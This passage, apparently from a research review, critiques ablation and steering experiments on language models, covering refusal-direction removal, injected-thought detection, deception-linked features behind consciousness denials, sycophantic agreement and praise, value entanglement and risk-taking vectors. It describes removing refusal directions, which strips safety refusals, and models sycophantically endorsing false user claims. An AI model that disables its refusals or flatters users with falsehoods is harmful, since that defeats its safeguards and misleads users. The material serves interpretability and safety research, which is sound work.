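Removing the refusal direction raised the models' ratings of technology, chatbots and natural entities as well as of themselves. The models' ratings of themselves and of chatbots did not differ significantly in any condition. One would expect this pattern if the ablation had made the models more inclined to agree with whatever a question suggests (agreement bias). The questionnaire cannot rule this out because a higher number means more mind on every item.

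The ratings for humans rose from 7.00 to 7.57, which was not a significant increase. This seems to be only weak evidence against agreement bias. A model that gave higher numbers to everything should have rated humans higher too, but the human ratings had less room to rise. As a share of the distance to 10, the increase was 19% for humans, 22% for technology, 26% for chatbots and for animals, 27% for natural entities and 33% for the model itself, so humans are not much of an exception on this measure. In the March result, Kim and colleagues found a larger increase for humans, of 0.74, which was on the border of significance in their main analysis (p = .050) and clearly significant in a second one.

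The flat ratings for humans under steering are not evidence against agreement bias. The consciousness vector brought the ratings for every category to between 6.8 and 7.5, so the models attributed about as much mind to cars and television sets as to people. A model that answered roughly 7 to every question would produce these results, including the flat ratings for humans, which were already at 7.

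Other results are harder to explain by agreement alone. After the refusal direction was removed, the models still distinguished between technology and humans, rating them 3.66 and 7.57. Gemma-2-9B raised its rating for agency much more than its rating for consciousness, although a tendency to agree should raise both. Kim and colleagues also report that steering made the models' answers to the General Social Survey happier and more hopeful. This would be surprising if the models had just agreed with everything, because the survey includes pessimistic statements, such as that one hardly ever expects things to go one's way. Agreement bias could therefore explain much of the effect of steering on the questionnaire and some of the effect of ablation, but probably not all of either.

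Reverse-keyed questions, in which a higher number means less mind, would help to settle this. An example is "To what extent do you lack conscious experience?" A model might answer 2 to the ordinary question and 8 to the reversed one. If an ablation makes it more inclined to claim consciousness, the answers might become 4 and 6. If the ablation only makes it more agreeable, they might become 4 and 10. Subtracting the reversed answer from 10 and averaging the result with the ordinary answer gives a score of 2 before the ablation. Afterwards the score is 4 in the first case and still 2 in the second, because the added agreement cancels out. This only works if the model handles negation properly, which small models may not always do.

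### Ability to detect and willingness to say yes

Nobody knows whether a model is conscious, so researchers cannot check whether an ablation makes its answers to that question more accurate. They can check this when they ask about something they put into the model themselves. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), researchers added vectors for 500 concepts, such as bread or justice, to the activations of Gemma3-27B. They told the model that they would inject a thought about a specific word on half the trials and asked whether it detected one. A second model judged the answers.

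The unmodified model reported an injected thought in 10.8% of injection trials and 0.0% of control trials. After the researchers removed refusal directions, these rates rose to 63.8% and 7.3%. The share of injection trials in which the model reported a thought and correctly named the concept rose from 4.6% to 24.1%. Removing random directions of matched size mostly gave no improvement, so general disruption of the model does not explain the effect. Four other models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, also improved, though by less.

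Since both rates rose, the model may have become better at detecting injections, or it may just have become more willing to say yes. Signal detection theory, developed for experiments on perception, separates the two. It assumes that each trial produces some amount of internal evidence and that the subject says yes when this evidence exceeds a threshold. With H for the rate of hits (correct detections) and F for the rate of false alarms, sensitivity is

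d′ = z(H) − z(F),

and the response criterion is

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)].

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A higher d′ means the subject distinguishes the two kinds of trial better, and a higher c means the subject is more reluctant to say yes.

For the model without its refusal directions, z(0.638) = 0.35 and z(0.073) = −1.45, so d′ = 1.81 and c = 0.55. For the unmodified model, z(0.108) = −1.24, but z(0) is minus infinity, so d′ and c are not finite. The usual remedy is to count half a false alarm instead of none, which makes F equal to 1/(2N) for N control trials, but d′ and c then depend on N.

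| Model | False-alarm rate used | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified, if N = 100 | 0.5% | 1.34 | 1.91 |
| Unmodified, if N = 500 | 0.1% | 1.85 | 2.16 |
| Unmodified, if N = 1,000 | 0.05% | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Refusal directions removed | 7.3% | 1.81 | 0.55 |

The criterion falls steeply under every assumption, so the ablation clearly made the model more willing to report a thought, but sensitivity could have risen, stayed the same or fallen. The researchers' summary measure, the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, rose from 10.8 to 56.5 points, but a change in willingness alone can produce that rise. A model with a d′ of 1.81 that was reluctant enough to have a hit rate of only 10.8% would give a false alarm in about 0.12% of control trials, so a few hundred control trials would usually contain no false alarms.

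This fits the researchers' interpretation fairly well. They argue that the unmodified model can already detect many injections but doesn't report them because it was trained to deny having thoughts. Other results in the study support this. A single trained vector, always added to the model, raised detection by about 75 points on concepts not used in training, still without false alarms. The researchers also fine-tuned five models to prefer answers that affirm something like internal states, and detection rose in all five with few false alarms. Training the models instead to write in an emotional style sharply increased false alarms.

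The model correctly named the injected concept in 43% of its reports before the ablation and 38% after it, far more often than by guessing among so many concepts, so the additional reports also carry information. But naming a concept may not require detecting an injection, because adding a vector for bread makes the word "bread" more likely anyway. When the researchers reset 200 features that promote the answer "No" to their values without an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they also made the model begin its answer by claiming to detect a thought, it still named the concept in 46.2% of cases, compared with 57.7% before the reset. A model that only became more willing to say yes could therefore still name many concepts correctly.

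Calculating d′ assumes that the evidence is normally distributed with equal variance, which is doubtful here. In the researchers' main setting, with stronger injections, the unmodified model never detected 63 of the 500 concepts and detected another 55 at least 90% of the time. A better comparison would use the probabilities each model assigns to "Yes" and "No". Researchers could vary the threshold on the difference between these probabilities and compare the two models' hit rates at the same false-alarm rate.

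Removing refusal directions made Gemma3-27B more likely to say yes, but it still said yes far more often when there was something to detect. This is mildly reassuring for the studies of mind attribution, because the ablation need not produce indiscriminate agreement, at least in this larger and newer model.

### Features linked to deception

If training teaches models to deny being conscious, their denials might be insincere. Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) investigated this in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*. They prompted Llama 3.3 70B to focus on its own focusing, without mentioning consciousness, and then asked whether it was subjectively conscious in that moment.

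The researchers changed the strength of features associated with deception and roleplay while the model answered. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to express a model's activations as a combination of many features, each ideally with one recognisable theme. In each trial, they turned two to four of these features down or up together. The model claimed to be conscious in 96% of 50 trials with the features turned down, and in 16% of 50 trials with them turned up.

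Turning up roleplay made claims of experience less common, but they should have become more common if it made the model play a conscious character. Berg and colleagues therefore suggest that the model may be roleplaying when it denies experience. A general tendency to say yes is unlikely to explain the claims, because the same changes produced no claims of experience after other prompts, such as one about writing a history of Rome.

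Berg and colleagues tested whether the features affect honesty more widely by running TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The model's average truthfulness score was 0.44 with the features turned down and 0.20 with them turned up. But both scores come from altered models. If the unmodified model also scores 0.44, the whole gap comes from turning the features up. Turning them down would then not improve honesty, and the increase in claims of consciousness would need a different explanation. Even a real gain in honesty about common misconceptions would not show that the model has accurate knowledge of its own experience. Berg and colleagues acknowledge that a model could imitate human self-descriptions without representing this as roleplay.

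Turning a feature down also differs from removing it. Berg and colleagues added a negative multiple of each feature's direction, with settings as low as −0.6, which can overshoot zero like any steering against a trait. If a feature is already inactive when the model denies being conscious, removing it would change nothing, but turning it down would still push the activations into an unusual state. The 96% result therefore measures the effect of steering away from deception. To test whether ordinary denials depend on these features, the researchers would have to set them to zero.

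Kaiser and Enderby (2026) reached a different conclusion in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models*. They put about 50 questions on consciousness to models from the Qwen, Llama and GPT-OSS families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. The models attributed consciousness to humans but said they were not conscious themselves. Larger Qwen models denied being conscious more confidently than smaller ones.

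To test whether the denials were sincere, they trained classifiers to predict from a model's activations whether the true answer to a question is yes. Some training examples included an instruction to answer yes to every question, or no to every question, so the classifiers would learn to predict the true answer rather than the answer the model was about to give. The classifiers gave no clear evidence that the denials were untruthful when applied to the questions about consciousness.

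The two studies contradict each other less than their titles suggest. Kaiser and Enderby did not use the self-referential prompt, and without it Berg and colleagues found no claims of experience in Llama either. The classifiers are also limited because they were trained on questions with settled answers. For consciousness, they may detect whatever answer the model's training presented as settled. If training taught a model that it is not conscious, both its answers and its activations would reflect this, whether or not it is true.

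Kaiser and Enderby also asked every question in a negated form, such as whether it is true that the model does not have subjective experiences. The mind-attribution questionnaire has no reverse-keyed items like these. Qwen3-32B affirmed that humans are conscious and rejected the negated versions, so it could handle the negation. Giving Kim and colleagues' models both forms of each item, before and after removing the refusal direction, would show how much of the rise from 2.17 to 4.77 comes from a tendency to agree.

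## Two kinds of sycophancy and genuine agreement, each removed in turn

Kim and colleagues removed one direction, so they could find at most a single dissociation. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues compared three behaviours in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) and removed the subspace for each in turn, which made it possible to find double dissociations.

Two of the three behaviours are forms of sycophancy. In sycophantic agreement, the model repeats a user's false claim. In sycophantic praise, it compliments the user extravagantly, whether or not the user is right. In the third behaviour, genuine agreement, it repeats a user's true claim. If a user says that 18 − 12 = 5 and the model replies that the user is brilliant and the answer is 5, the reply counts as both sycophantic agreement and sycophantic praise. These definitions leave out other forms of sycophancy, such as abandoning a correct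 answer when the user pushes back.

A model may repeat a user's false claim only because it can't produce the correct answer. The researchers therefore used only questions that the model answered correctly in at least 80% of 50 attempts when no user had suggested an answer.

### Removing one subspace and detecting the others

Vennemeyer and colleagues built nine datasets, one of arithmetic and eight of simple facts, such as which country a city is in. For each behaviour and dataset, they computed a difference-in-means vector at every layer from activations at the end of the response. The nine vectors for a behaviour span a subspace of at most nine dimensions, which they removed with the formula for several directions.

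They measured how well a direction detects a behaviour by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen response with the behaviour extends further along the direction than a randomly chosen response without it. A value of 1 means perfect detection, and 0.5 means detection no better than chance.

In Qwen3-30B, the AUROC for sycophantic and genuine agreement was about 0.6 to 0.8 in layers 5 to 15 and above 0.97 in layers 20 to 30. The early layers distinguished agreement from disagreement but not true claims from false ones. In those layers, the directions for the two kinds of agreement had a cosine similarity of about 0.99, which fell to about 0.07 by layer 25 and then rose somewhat. Praise was easy to detect by layer 8, and its direction stayed nearly orthogonal to both agreement directions throughout.

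The table shows what happened in the later layers when the researchers removed each subspace.

| Subspace removed | Sycophantic agreement | Genuine agreement | Praise | What the removal adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic agreement | near chance | still detectable | still detectable | Only single dissociations: sycophantic agreement may just be easier to disrupt |
| Genuine agreement | still detectable | near chance | still detectable | A double dissociation between the two kinds of agreement |
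| Praise | still detectable | still detectable | near chance | Double dissociations between praise and each kind of agreement |

Four other models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, showed the same pattern. In roughly the first ten layers, removing the direction for either kind of agreement also made the other kind harder to detect, as expected, since the two directions are almost identical there.

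In 1988, the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice described how a difference in difficulty alone can produce a single dissociation. Suppose two abilities depend on the same system, but one needs 80% of its capacity and the other needs only 50%. Damage that leaves 60% of the capacity will abolish the first ability and spare the second. No amount of damage to this system will do the reverse, so if a second removal has the opposite result, a difference in difficulty alone can't explain both results.

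In the sycophancy experiment, however, half of each double dissociation was close to a mathematical certainty. The researchers detected a behaviour by computing h·w, where h is the activation and w is the direction for that behaviour. If the columns of U are an orthonormal basis of the removed subspace, the score after removal is

(h − UUᵀh)·w = h·(w − UUᵀw).

Removing the subspace from the activation thus changes the score in the same way as removing it from w. When w lies inside the subspace, w − UUᵀw is zero and so is every score. Vennemeyer and colleagues built each subspace from the directions they used for detection, so detection had to fall to about chance if they kept all the dimensions. The values they report for sycophantic agreement, about 0.44 to 0.55, could be rounding error.

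Only the entries marked "still detectable" could have turned out differently, and they add little information beyond the cosine similarities. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.07, removing one leaves 99.8% of the other's length, while at 0.99 it leaves 14%. The removals do show that the separation holds for all nine datasets together, which a cosine similarity between two vectors can't do.

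These removals also did not test behaviour, so the evidence on behaviour comes from steering. The researchers recomputed the scores from the altered activations but did not let the model write an answer from them. This matters because a model may not use information that a probe can read, as Elazar and colleagues showed with BERT.

### Steering, and whether one agreement dial would be enough

Vennemeyer and colleagues steered three of the models by adding four times the difference in means at one layer. In Qwen3-30B, steering towards sycophantic agreement changed its rate by an average of 16.6 percentage points across layers, and the larger of the two side effects averaged 1.0 point. Steering against genuine agreement changed its rate by 8.7 points with a side effect of 0.4, and steering towards praise changed its rate by 9.3 points with a side effect of 0.4. The behaviours separated less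 cleanly in Llama-3.1-8B, where steering towards praise changed its rate by 38.8 points with a side effect of 7.9.

They then repeated the steering in Qwen3-30B after projecting out the subspaces of the other two behaviours. They describe what remains as the component that the other two do not explain, which suggests they removed the subspaces from the steering vector and not from the activations. Steering still changed mainly the target behaviour, so its effect did not depend on any component shared with the other two.

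However, the starting rates make sycophantic and genuine agreement look more separate than they may be. Half of the users' claims were true, and the unsteered model agreed with nearly all of these and almost none of the false ones. The researchers steered sycophantic agreement up and genuine agreement down. If a single mechanism controlled both, they would have seen the same results, because agreement with true claims could hardly rise and agreement with false claims could hardly fall. Projecting out the other subspaces first does not solve this problem, because the starting rates are the same.

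A second experiment is more informative. The researchers used 2,451 TruthfulQA-based prompts in which a user suggests an answer, and did not filter them by what the model knew, so both rates had room to rise. The table lists the results for Qwen3-30B as percentages of all answers, in order of sycophantic agreement.

| Steering | Sycophantic agreement | Genuine agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Against sycophantic agreement | 45.3% | 6.0% |
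| Against genuine agreement | 49.6% | 5.3% |
| None | 49.8% | 6.2% |
| Towards genuine agreement | 50.7% | 9.1% |
| Towards sycophantic agreement | 52.7% | 6.3% |

A single process can produce even a double dissociation if it raises one behaviour while lowering the other. The psychologists John Dunn and Kim Kirsner proposed a stricter criterion in 1988, and returned to the subject in *What can we infer from double dissociations?* (2003). Their criterion is a reversed association, in which two measures rise together across some conditions and move in opposite directions across others. Kadlec and van Rooij describe this pattern as sufficient to infer at least two processes. A single process cannot produce it if each measure only ever rises, or only ever falls, as the process strengthens.

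The results in the table fit this pattern. Genuine agreement rises from 6.0% to 9.1% as sycophantic agreement rises from 45.3% to 50.7%, then falls to 6.3% as sycophantic agreement reaches 52.7%. This reversal is better evidence against the idea that one variable controls both kinds of agreement than the larger effects in the filtered data are. But it depends on a difference of 2 points in sycophantic agreement, and Vennemeyer and colleagues report no margins of error for these figures.

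Their evidence on praise is narrower because they measured it by having the model complete a sentence beginning "you are" and classifying the adjective it produced. The steering results therefore do not show how often the model would flatter a user unprompted.

### Double dissociations without separate modules

Damage can impair one process more than another even when neither has its own module. Some patients with brain damage have more trouble with concrete words such as "table" and others with abstract words such as "truth", which had suggested that the brain handles the two kinds separately. In *Double dissociation without modularity* (1995), David Plaut produced both patterns by damaging a neural network that he had trained to read words, although the network had no separate part for either kind.

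*Commentary on Thomas* explains how the network could still show both deficits. Plaut gave concrete words more semantic features than abstract ones, so concrete words made better use of the recurrent connections, which feed activity back into the network, and depended less on the feed-forward connections, which carry activity from spelling to meaning. Damaging the feed-forward connections mainly impaired abstract words, and damaging the recurrent connections mainly impaired concrete words, even though both kinds of word used both sets of connections.

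The double dissociation did show that the two sets of connections make different contributions, but it would be a mistake to label one set the module for concrete words and the other the module for abstract words. Shallice, Glasspool and Houghton (1995) similarly argued, using models of spelling as examples, that the effects of damage can be informative even about networks without strict modules. Chater concluded that double dissociation is not reliable as a general principle, so researchers should judge each inference from it on its merits.

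Plaut's objection applies fully to directions in a language model. Every layer reads from the same residual stream, so two directions can have different effects without belonging to separate systems. The experimenters also chose the categories, which *Commentary on Thomas* identifies as a weakness of the standard reasoning. Sycophantic and genuine agreement differ by definition in whether the model's answer is true. A direction that separates them might therefore represent falsehood rather than deference to the user. One could check this by measuring how far responses extend along the sycophantic agreement direction when the user correctly says 6 and the model answers 5. If they extend as far as real sycophancy does, the direction mostly represents falsehood. Vennemeyer and colleagues acknowledge that the relation between sycophantic agreement and honesty is an open question.

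A different objection, from Juola and Plunkett's *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, has less force here. They produced apparent double dissociations in a network with a single mechanism and explained them as the tails of a bell curve. If many random lesions each affect two abilities by slightly different amounts, a few will mainly hurt one ability and a few will mainly hurt the other. This is a serious concern in neuropsychology, where researchers often report on rare patients. Vennemeyer and colleagues had little opportunity to pick out extreme cases, because they fitted their directions before measuring the effects of steering, reported all three directions and averaged over layers. The objection would apply to a researcher who tried thousands of sets of attention heads and reported the two that gave the clearest contrast.

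*Interpreting double dissociations in connectionist networks* points out that inferring structure from damage also assumes that damage can affect one component without changing the rest of the system. Ablation in a language model may violate this assumption, because later layers receive unfamiliar inputs. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) therefore treat such damage as a stress test rather than as a measure of what a part normally does.

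Roll and colleagues also show how to check whether two lesions differ only in severity. They zeroed weights in five models with about a billion parameters each and scored the output for symptoms of aphasia, the language impairments that brain damage can cause. Damage to attention produced at least one symptom in 56.8% of responses, and damage to MLPs did so in 59.4%. MLP damage led more often to vague or off-topic text, while attention damage disproportionately affected fluency and the sound patterns of words. This difference in symptoms was small, but it remained when they compared lesions with a similar total number of symptoms, so severity alone does not explain it.

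### When changing one value changes the others

In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) found a case where separation fails. They asked models to rate sentences for morality, grammar and economic value. One set of 68 sentences combined 17 actions, from very immoral to very moral, with four levels of grammatical error. A second set combined the same actions with irrelevant objects of different prices, such as a cheap or an expensive watch on a nurse's wrist. People's ratings of morality and grammar were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.05), as intended.

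In Qwen2.5-7B, the correlation was 0.46. When rating grammar from −10 to 10, the model gave −3.77 to a correct sentence about abandoning one's children and 9.29 to one about paying for clean water in poor villages, even though the second sentence had a small mistake. Its ratings of economic value had a correlation of 0.73 with its moral ratings, but at most 0.30 with actual prices. Its moral ratings, however, hardly depended on grammar or price. Several other open models showed similar confusion, but GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 showed almost none.

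Cho and colleagues fitted a direction d for each kind of value by difference in means and changed the activations at one layer at a time:

x′ = x − α(x·d)d.

Setting α = 1 removes the component. Removal did not reliably change even the ratings it should have changed, so they used α = 2, which reverses the component. If a kind act has a component of 3 along the morality direction and a cruel act has −3, removal changes both to 0, while reversal changes them to −3 and 3.

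Reversing the morality component in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-7B lowered the correlation between its moral ratings and people's from 0.92 to 0.68. It also raised the correlation between economic ratings and real prices from 0.20 to 0.55 at the best layer, and brought grammar ratings closer to people's. Ratings of animal size, the temperature of US states and the wetness of weather did not change consistently, so reversal did not simply disrupt all ratings. Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-Small-24B gave similar results.

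Cho and colleagues describe this as repair by "selective ablation", but reversal tests something different from removal. Suppose the grammar rating is the correct rating plus half the moral component, so that a kind sentence gets 1.5 points too many and a cruel one 1.5 too few. Removing the moral component would eliminate these errors. Reversing it would swap the two errors, so the ratings would be just as inaccurate as before.

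The ratings improved, which suggests that the reversed component cancelled moral information that reached the ratings by another route. If half of the bias came through the direction and half through something else, removal would halve the bias and reversal would eliminate it. This would also explain why removal had such weak effects. The moral ratings fit this explanation because their correlation with people's ratings stayed clearly positive, whereas it should have become negative if the reversed component had been the model's only source of moral information.

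The reversal is therefore good evidence that moral information influences ratings of grammar and price. It does not show how the model would rate them without the morality component, so it cannot establish that the confusion depends on that component. Reversal can also push activations outside their normal range. If kind acts extend 8 units along the direction and cruel acts 4, reversal moves them to −8 and −4, values that ordinary sentences may never produce.

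### An agent whose self-model is known

Nobody knows in advance which properties of a language model are separate. In *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?*, Phua (2025) instead built small agents whose structure partly determines which properties are separate. The agents move around a grid, identify which of two noisy cues they saw and report their confidence. Each agent has a workspace, which is a small memory that supplies information to its other parts, and a self-model, which compresses the workspace's contents and the agent's intended action into a short vector. Phua does not claim that the agents are conscious.

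In the main experiment, the agent's choice of action depended directly on the workspace, while its confidence depended only on the self-model. Phua set the self-model's output to zero without retraining the agents. Across 20 agents, average accuracy fell from 88.5% to 88.2%. The AUROC for confidence, the probability that a correct answer receives higher confidence than an incorrect one, fell from 0.92 to 0.50.

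This removal impaired confidence and spared accuracy, which is a single dissociation, although Phua calls it a double one. A double dissociation would also require a removal that lowered accuracy and spared confidence, and the study has none. Disabling the workspace also reduced the AUROC for confidence to about chance, and in a separate memory task it reduced success from 99.5% to 0%. This suggests that task performance and confidence both depend on the workspace, but only confidence depends on the self-model.

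The wiring guaranteed the main result. With the self-model's output fixed at zero, the part that produces confidence receives the same input on every trial and cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Accuracy could not depend on the self-model because no connection led from it to the choice of action. The result therefore works as a positive control, a test with a known answer. If accuracy had fallen sharply or the AUROC had stayed at 0.92, the removal or the measurement would have been faulty.

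Phua also found that agents with a workspace but no self-model fell to 75% accuracy when noise of about 4% of the signal's size was added to the workspace. Agents with a self-model stayed above 80% even at 50% noise. They remained robust when Phua switched off the self-model and let the workspace control their actions, so their robustness must have come from something other than the self-model, perhaps their training. Ablation can therefore show that a plausible guess about what a component does is wrong, even when the experimenter designed the component.

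Known cases like this cannot validate inferring a property of a language model from a fitted direction. Phua knew where the self-model was, that all of it had been removed, and that confidence had no other source. A researcher who fits a direction for sycophantic agreement knows none of this. Even when a system is known to have separate parts, removals may not reveal them. *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* describes systematic damage to a simple electrical system and argues that double dissociations typically do not reveal the structure of a modular system.

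In a closer test, one team would train two behaviours into several language models, with a shared cause in some models and separate causes in others. A second team, without knowing which models were which, would fit directions, remove each in turn and try to identify the models with a shared cause. This would show how often crossed removals give the right answer when the directions are uncertain and the model has other ways to produce the same behaviour.

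## Reported and enacted risk-taking

A model's answers to questions about risk-taking often don't predict its actions. If they did, auditors could save a lot of work by using questionnaires, which are easy to run. Kocielnik and colleagues point to a similar gap in people. In a large study, questionnaires about risk agreed with one another, but risk-taking games agreed only weakly with each other and with the questionnaires.

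With people, researchers can only compare scores across individuals. With a language model, they can add a vector to the activations while the model fills in a questionnaire, add the same vector while it plays a game, and see which answers change. Kocielnik and colleagues did this to investigate three possible explanations of the gap between reported and enacted risk-taking. The model may compute self-report and behaviour from different internal representations. It may have one representation that separate processes turn into a rating or an action. Or the gap may come from the prompts, because a questionnaire and a game start the model in different states.

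### Two games and two questionnaires

In the Columbia Card Task, the player faces 32 face-down cards. Most add points, but a known number are loss cards, and turning one over brings a large penalty and ends the round. In the Balloon Analogue Risk Task, each pump of a balloon adds money to a temporary bank. The player can stop and collect the money at any time, but loses it if the balloon bursts first, which happens at an unknown point. In both games, continuing increases both the possible gain and the risk.

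Kocielnik and colleagues asked each model to state in advance how many cards it would turn over or how many pumps it would make. They read the probability of every possible answer k directly from the model instead of sampling one, and scored the card game as

log P(k > 16) − log P(k ≤ 16).

A model that gives a 20% probability to turning over more than half of the cards has a score of about −1.4, and a 50% probability corresponds to a score of 0. The balloon game has an equivalent score, but it is less trustworthy because the models rarely replied to that prompt with a bare number. Valid answers received only about 4% of the probability there, compared with 98% in the card game.

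The first questionnaire has 44 statements about personality, such as "is talkative", none of which mentions risk. The researchers combined its five traits into a risk profile, based on a finding that people who take more risks tend to be more extraverted and open, and less neurotic, agreeable and conscientious. The second lists 30 risky activities, such as bungee jumping or betting a day's income on a horse race, and the model rates how likely it would be to do each. Unlike the personality questionnaire, which has 16 reverse-keyed items, the risk questionnaire has none, so agreement bias could affect its results, as it could affect Kim and colleagues' ratings of mind.

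### Nine ways to build a risk vector

The researchers built steering vectors by nine methods, which they group into four families according to what the vector comes from.

Two methods use task instructions. One contrasts an instruction to take maximum risks and turn over as many cards as possible with an instruction to be extremely cautious. The other uses statements of intention, such as planning to follow a gain-seeking strategy in the card game. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026), an earlier prompting study by the same group, compared such intentions with Big Five traits because people's intentions towards a specific behaviour predict it much better than their broad traits do.

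Two methods use the model's own choices instead of a description of risk. For the first, the researchers showed the model 32 versions of the card game with different stakes and numbers of loss cards. They ranked the versions by how many cards the model expected to turn over and took the difference in means between the top and bottom halves. The second method fits a classifier to a similar split. The researchers also built equivalent vectors from the balloon game.

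Three methods use descriptions of a person who takes risks, such as someone who goes skydiving without hesitation. The last two use Big Five profiles of an outgoing, curious and careless person, without mentioning risk.

They steered four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Ministral-3-8B. They added each vector to the same middle layers for both games and questionnaires, once with a positive sign and once with a negative sign. A vector's swing is the difference between the two scores.

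### Measuring effects against random directions

Raw swings are hard to compare across models because some models react more strongly to any vector. In the card game, swings varied ten times as much in Qwen as in Ministral. Kocielnik and colleagues therefore also steered each model with eight random directions and divided every swing by the standard deviation of the random ones. For example, if the random swings in a model have a standard deviation of 0.05, a swing of 0.30 equals 6 control standard deviations. If their standard deviation is 0.5, the same swing equals only 0.6, and a random vector could easily have produced a swing that large.

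An effect counts if it is more than 3.5 control standard deviations from the random average in the intended direction. This threshold comes from the t distribution with seven degrees of freedom, which allows for the uncertainty of estimating the standard deviation from only eight directions. About 99% of that distribution lies between −3.5 and 3.5, so chance alone should put about 0.5% of results, or 0.2 out of 40, beyond the threshold in the intended direction.

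Testing whether the average swing differs from zero would have been too lenient. Each result averages 20 conditions with different system prompts, layers and wordings, so its standard error is small and even a shift of a fraction of a card would have been statistically significant.

The conversion worked well for three of the four measures. In the card game, it reduced the difference in spread between the most and least responsive models from 9.8-fold to 1.9-fold. For the fourth measure, the risk questionnaire, the difference grew from 4.2-fold to 5.7-fold, so pooled results from that questionnaire are the least reliable.

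In the table, a result is one method in one model on one game or questionnaire.

| Source of the vector | Behavioural results above 3.5 | Median behavioural effect | Median self-report effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task instructions | 11 of 16 | 6.2 | 6.9 (personality), 33.4 (risk) |
| Model's own choices | 16 of 16 | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of a risk-taker | 0 of 24 | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Big Five profiles | 0 of 16 | 0.4 | 8.9 |

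On self-report, task instructions passed the threshold in 24 of 32 results, and the two families of trait descriptions together passed it in 31 of 40. Describing a risk-taker changed the models' self-reports but left their play almost unchanged, while vectors from their own choices did roughly the opposite. This double dissociation rules out the simple explanation that behaviour is harder to shift than self-report, because the choice vectors shifted behaviour most.

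The pattern held when the researchers raised the strength of the trait vectors up to eightfold. The vectors' average effect on behaviour stayed between 0.0 and 1.3, though a few individual results passed the threshold at higher strengths, some towards risk and some towards caution. Putting the descriptions into the system prompt moved the models much further than steering at the normal strength, but the effect was still mostly on self-report.

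### Is the choice vector about risk?

The choice vectors had large effects on the games they were built from, but a vector built from one game retained only 7% of its effect on the other. In one comparison, a vector from the card game moved the card score by 0.85 and the balloon score by 0.12, while one from the balloon game moved the balloon score by 1.63 and the card score by 0.03. A general willingness to take risks should affect both games, so these vectors seem to carry something closer to the answer for one particular task. That makes their failure to change a personality questionnaire less surprising.

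Independent work gives some support for building vectors from choices. In *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) had Gemma-2-9B make 3,000 choices between pairs of gambles. After each choice they kept the gamble the model had picked and replaced the other with a new one, so preferred gambles survived more often. They used the survival rates to estimate the model's preference for each gamble, then fitted a vector that predicts this preference from the activations. Adding the vector shifted the model's choices between new gambles, such as an 80% chance of $4,000 against a certain $3,000. A vector built from the difference in mean activations between words about risk and words about safety had little effect.

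Unlike Kocielnik and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues report that their effects carried over to quite different tasks, including ratings of how risky everyday events are. But they chose the best layer separately for each test, using layer 39 for the gambles and layer 8 for the ratings. Moving both outcomes with the same vector at the same layers would be stronger evidence of a general risk disposition.

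### Removing the shortcuts

Task instructions were the only family that reliably changed both self-report and behaviour, so they were the best candidate for a disposition that the two share. But an order to turn over as many cards as possible is also an order to give a large number. The researchers built twelve "shortcut directions" for such surface features and removed these directions from the steering vectors.

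Seven of the twelve concern the games and never mention risk. They include contrasts between many and few cards, many and few pumps, and large and small numbers. Another keeps the number the same and changes only the nouns, from cards in a deck to boxes in a crate. The other five concern the questionnaires, including the rating format and agreement with the items.

Removing a direction is informative only if the direction has an effect, so the researchers first steered with each one alone. The direction for many cards changed behavior in the card game about one and a half times as much as the order to take maximum risks did. The direction for nouns had no clear effect on anything they measured.

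After all twelve directions were removed, the task-instruction vectors retained 32% of their behavioural effect (95% interval 18% to 47%), compared with 74% for the choice vectors. Most of the loss for the task-instruction vectors came from the quantity directions. Removing these alone reduced retention to 43%, while removing the rating-format or noun directions did not reduce it. Two other averaging methods gave 14% and 17% instead of 32%. The remaining effect did not pass the 3.5 threshold at any dose. On self-report, the task-instruction vectors retained roughly two thirds of their effect.

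Removing a small part of a vector can have a large effect. In one case, removing part of a task-instruction vector shortened it by 5% but reduced its effect on behaviour by 59%. Suppose a vector is (0.95, 0.31) and the model's behaviour is five times as sensitive to the second coordinate as to the first. The effect is 0.95 + 5 × 0.31 = 2.5. Removing the second coordinate leaves 95% of the length but reduces the effect to 0.95, which is 38% of the original.

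Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that the instructions' effect on behaviour was mostly a shortcut, though they acknowledge that the quantity cues may express part of the intended strategy. Their conclusion describes the ablation fairly, but "shortcut" may be too strong, because taking more risk in this game means turning over more cards. One could separate a push towards risk from a push towards large numbers by asking the model how many cards it would leave face down, so that the riskier answer is the smaller number. A vector that pushes towards large numbers would then make the model more cautious, while one that pushes towards risk would still make it take more risks.

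### Removing other families, one at a time and together

The researchers next removed families of vectors from one another. After they removed the families that change self-report, the task-instruction vectors retained 97% of their effect on behaviour and the choice vectors retained 92%. After they removed the family that changes only behaviour, the task-instruction vectors retained 102% of their effect on self-report. These results fit the geometry, since vectors for different outcomes were nearly at right angles, so the removals shortened them by less than 1%.

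In Vennemeyer and colleagues' removals, the angles almost entirely determined the detection scores. Here the researchers measured the models' answers after the removal, and even a small component can greatly affect those answers, so high retention was not guaranteed.

Within self-report, the results depended on how many families the researchers removed at once.

| Self-report effect of | Other families removed one at a time | Other families removed together |
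|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of a risk-taker | 72% | 7% |
| Big Five profiles | 76% | 33% |
| Task instructions | 93% | 51% |

Almost none of the effect of describing a risk-taker remains when the other families are all removed. From single removals alone, the effect would have seemed about three quarters independent of them.

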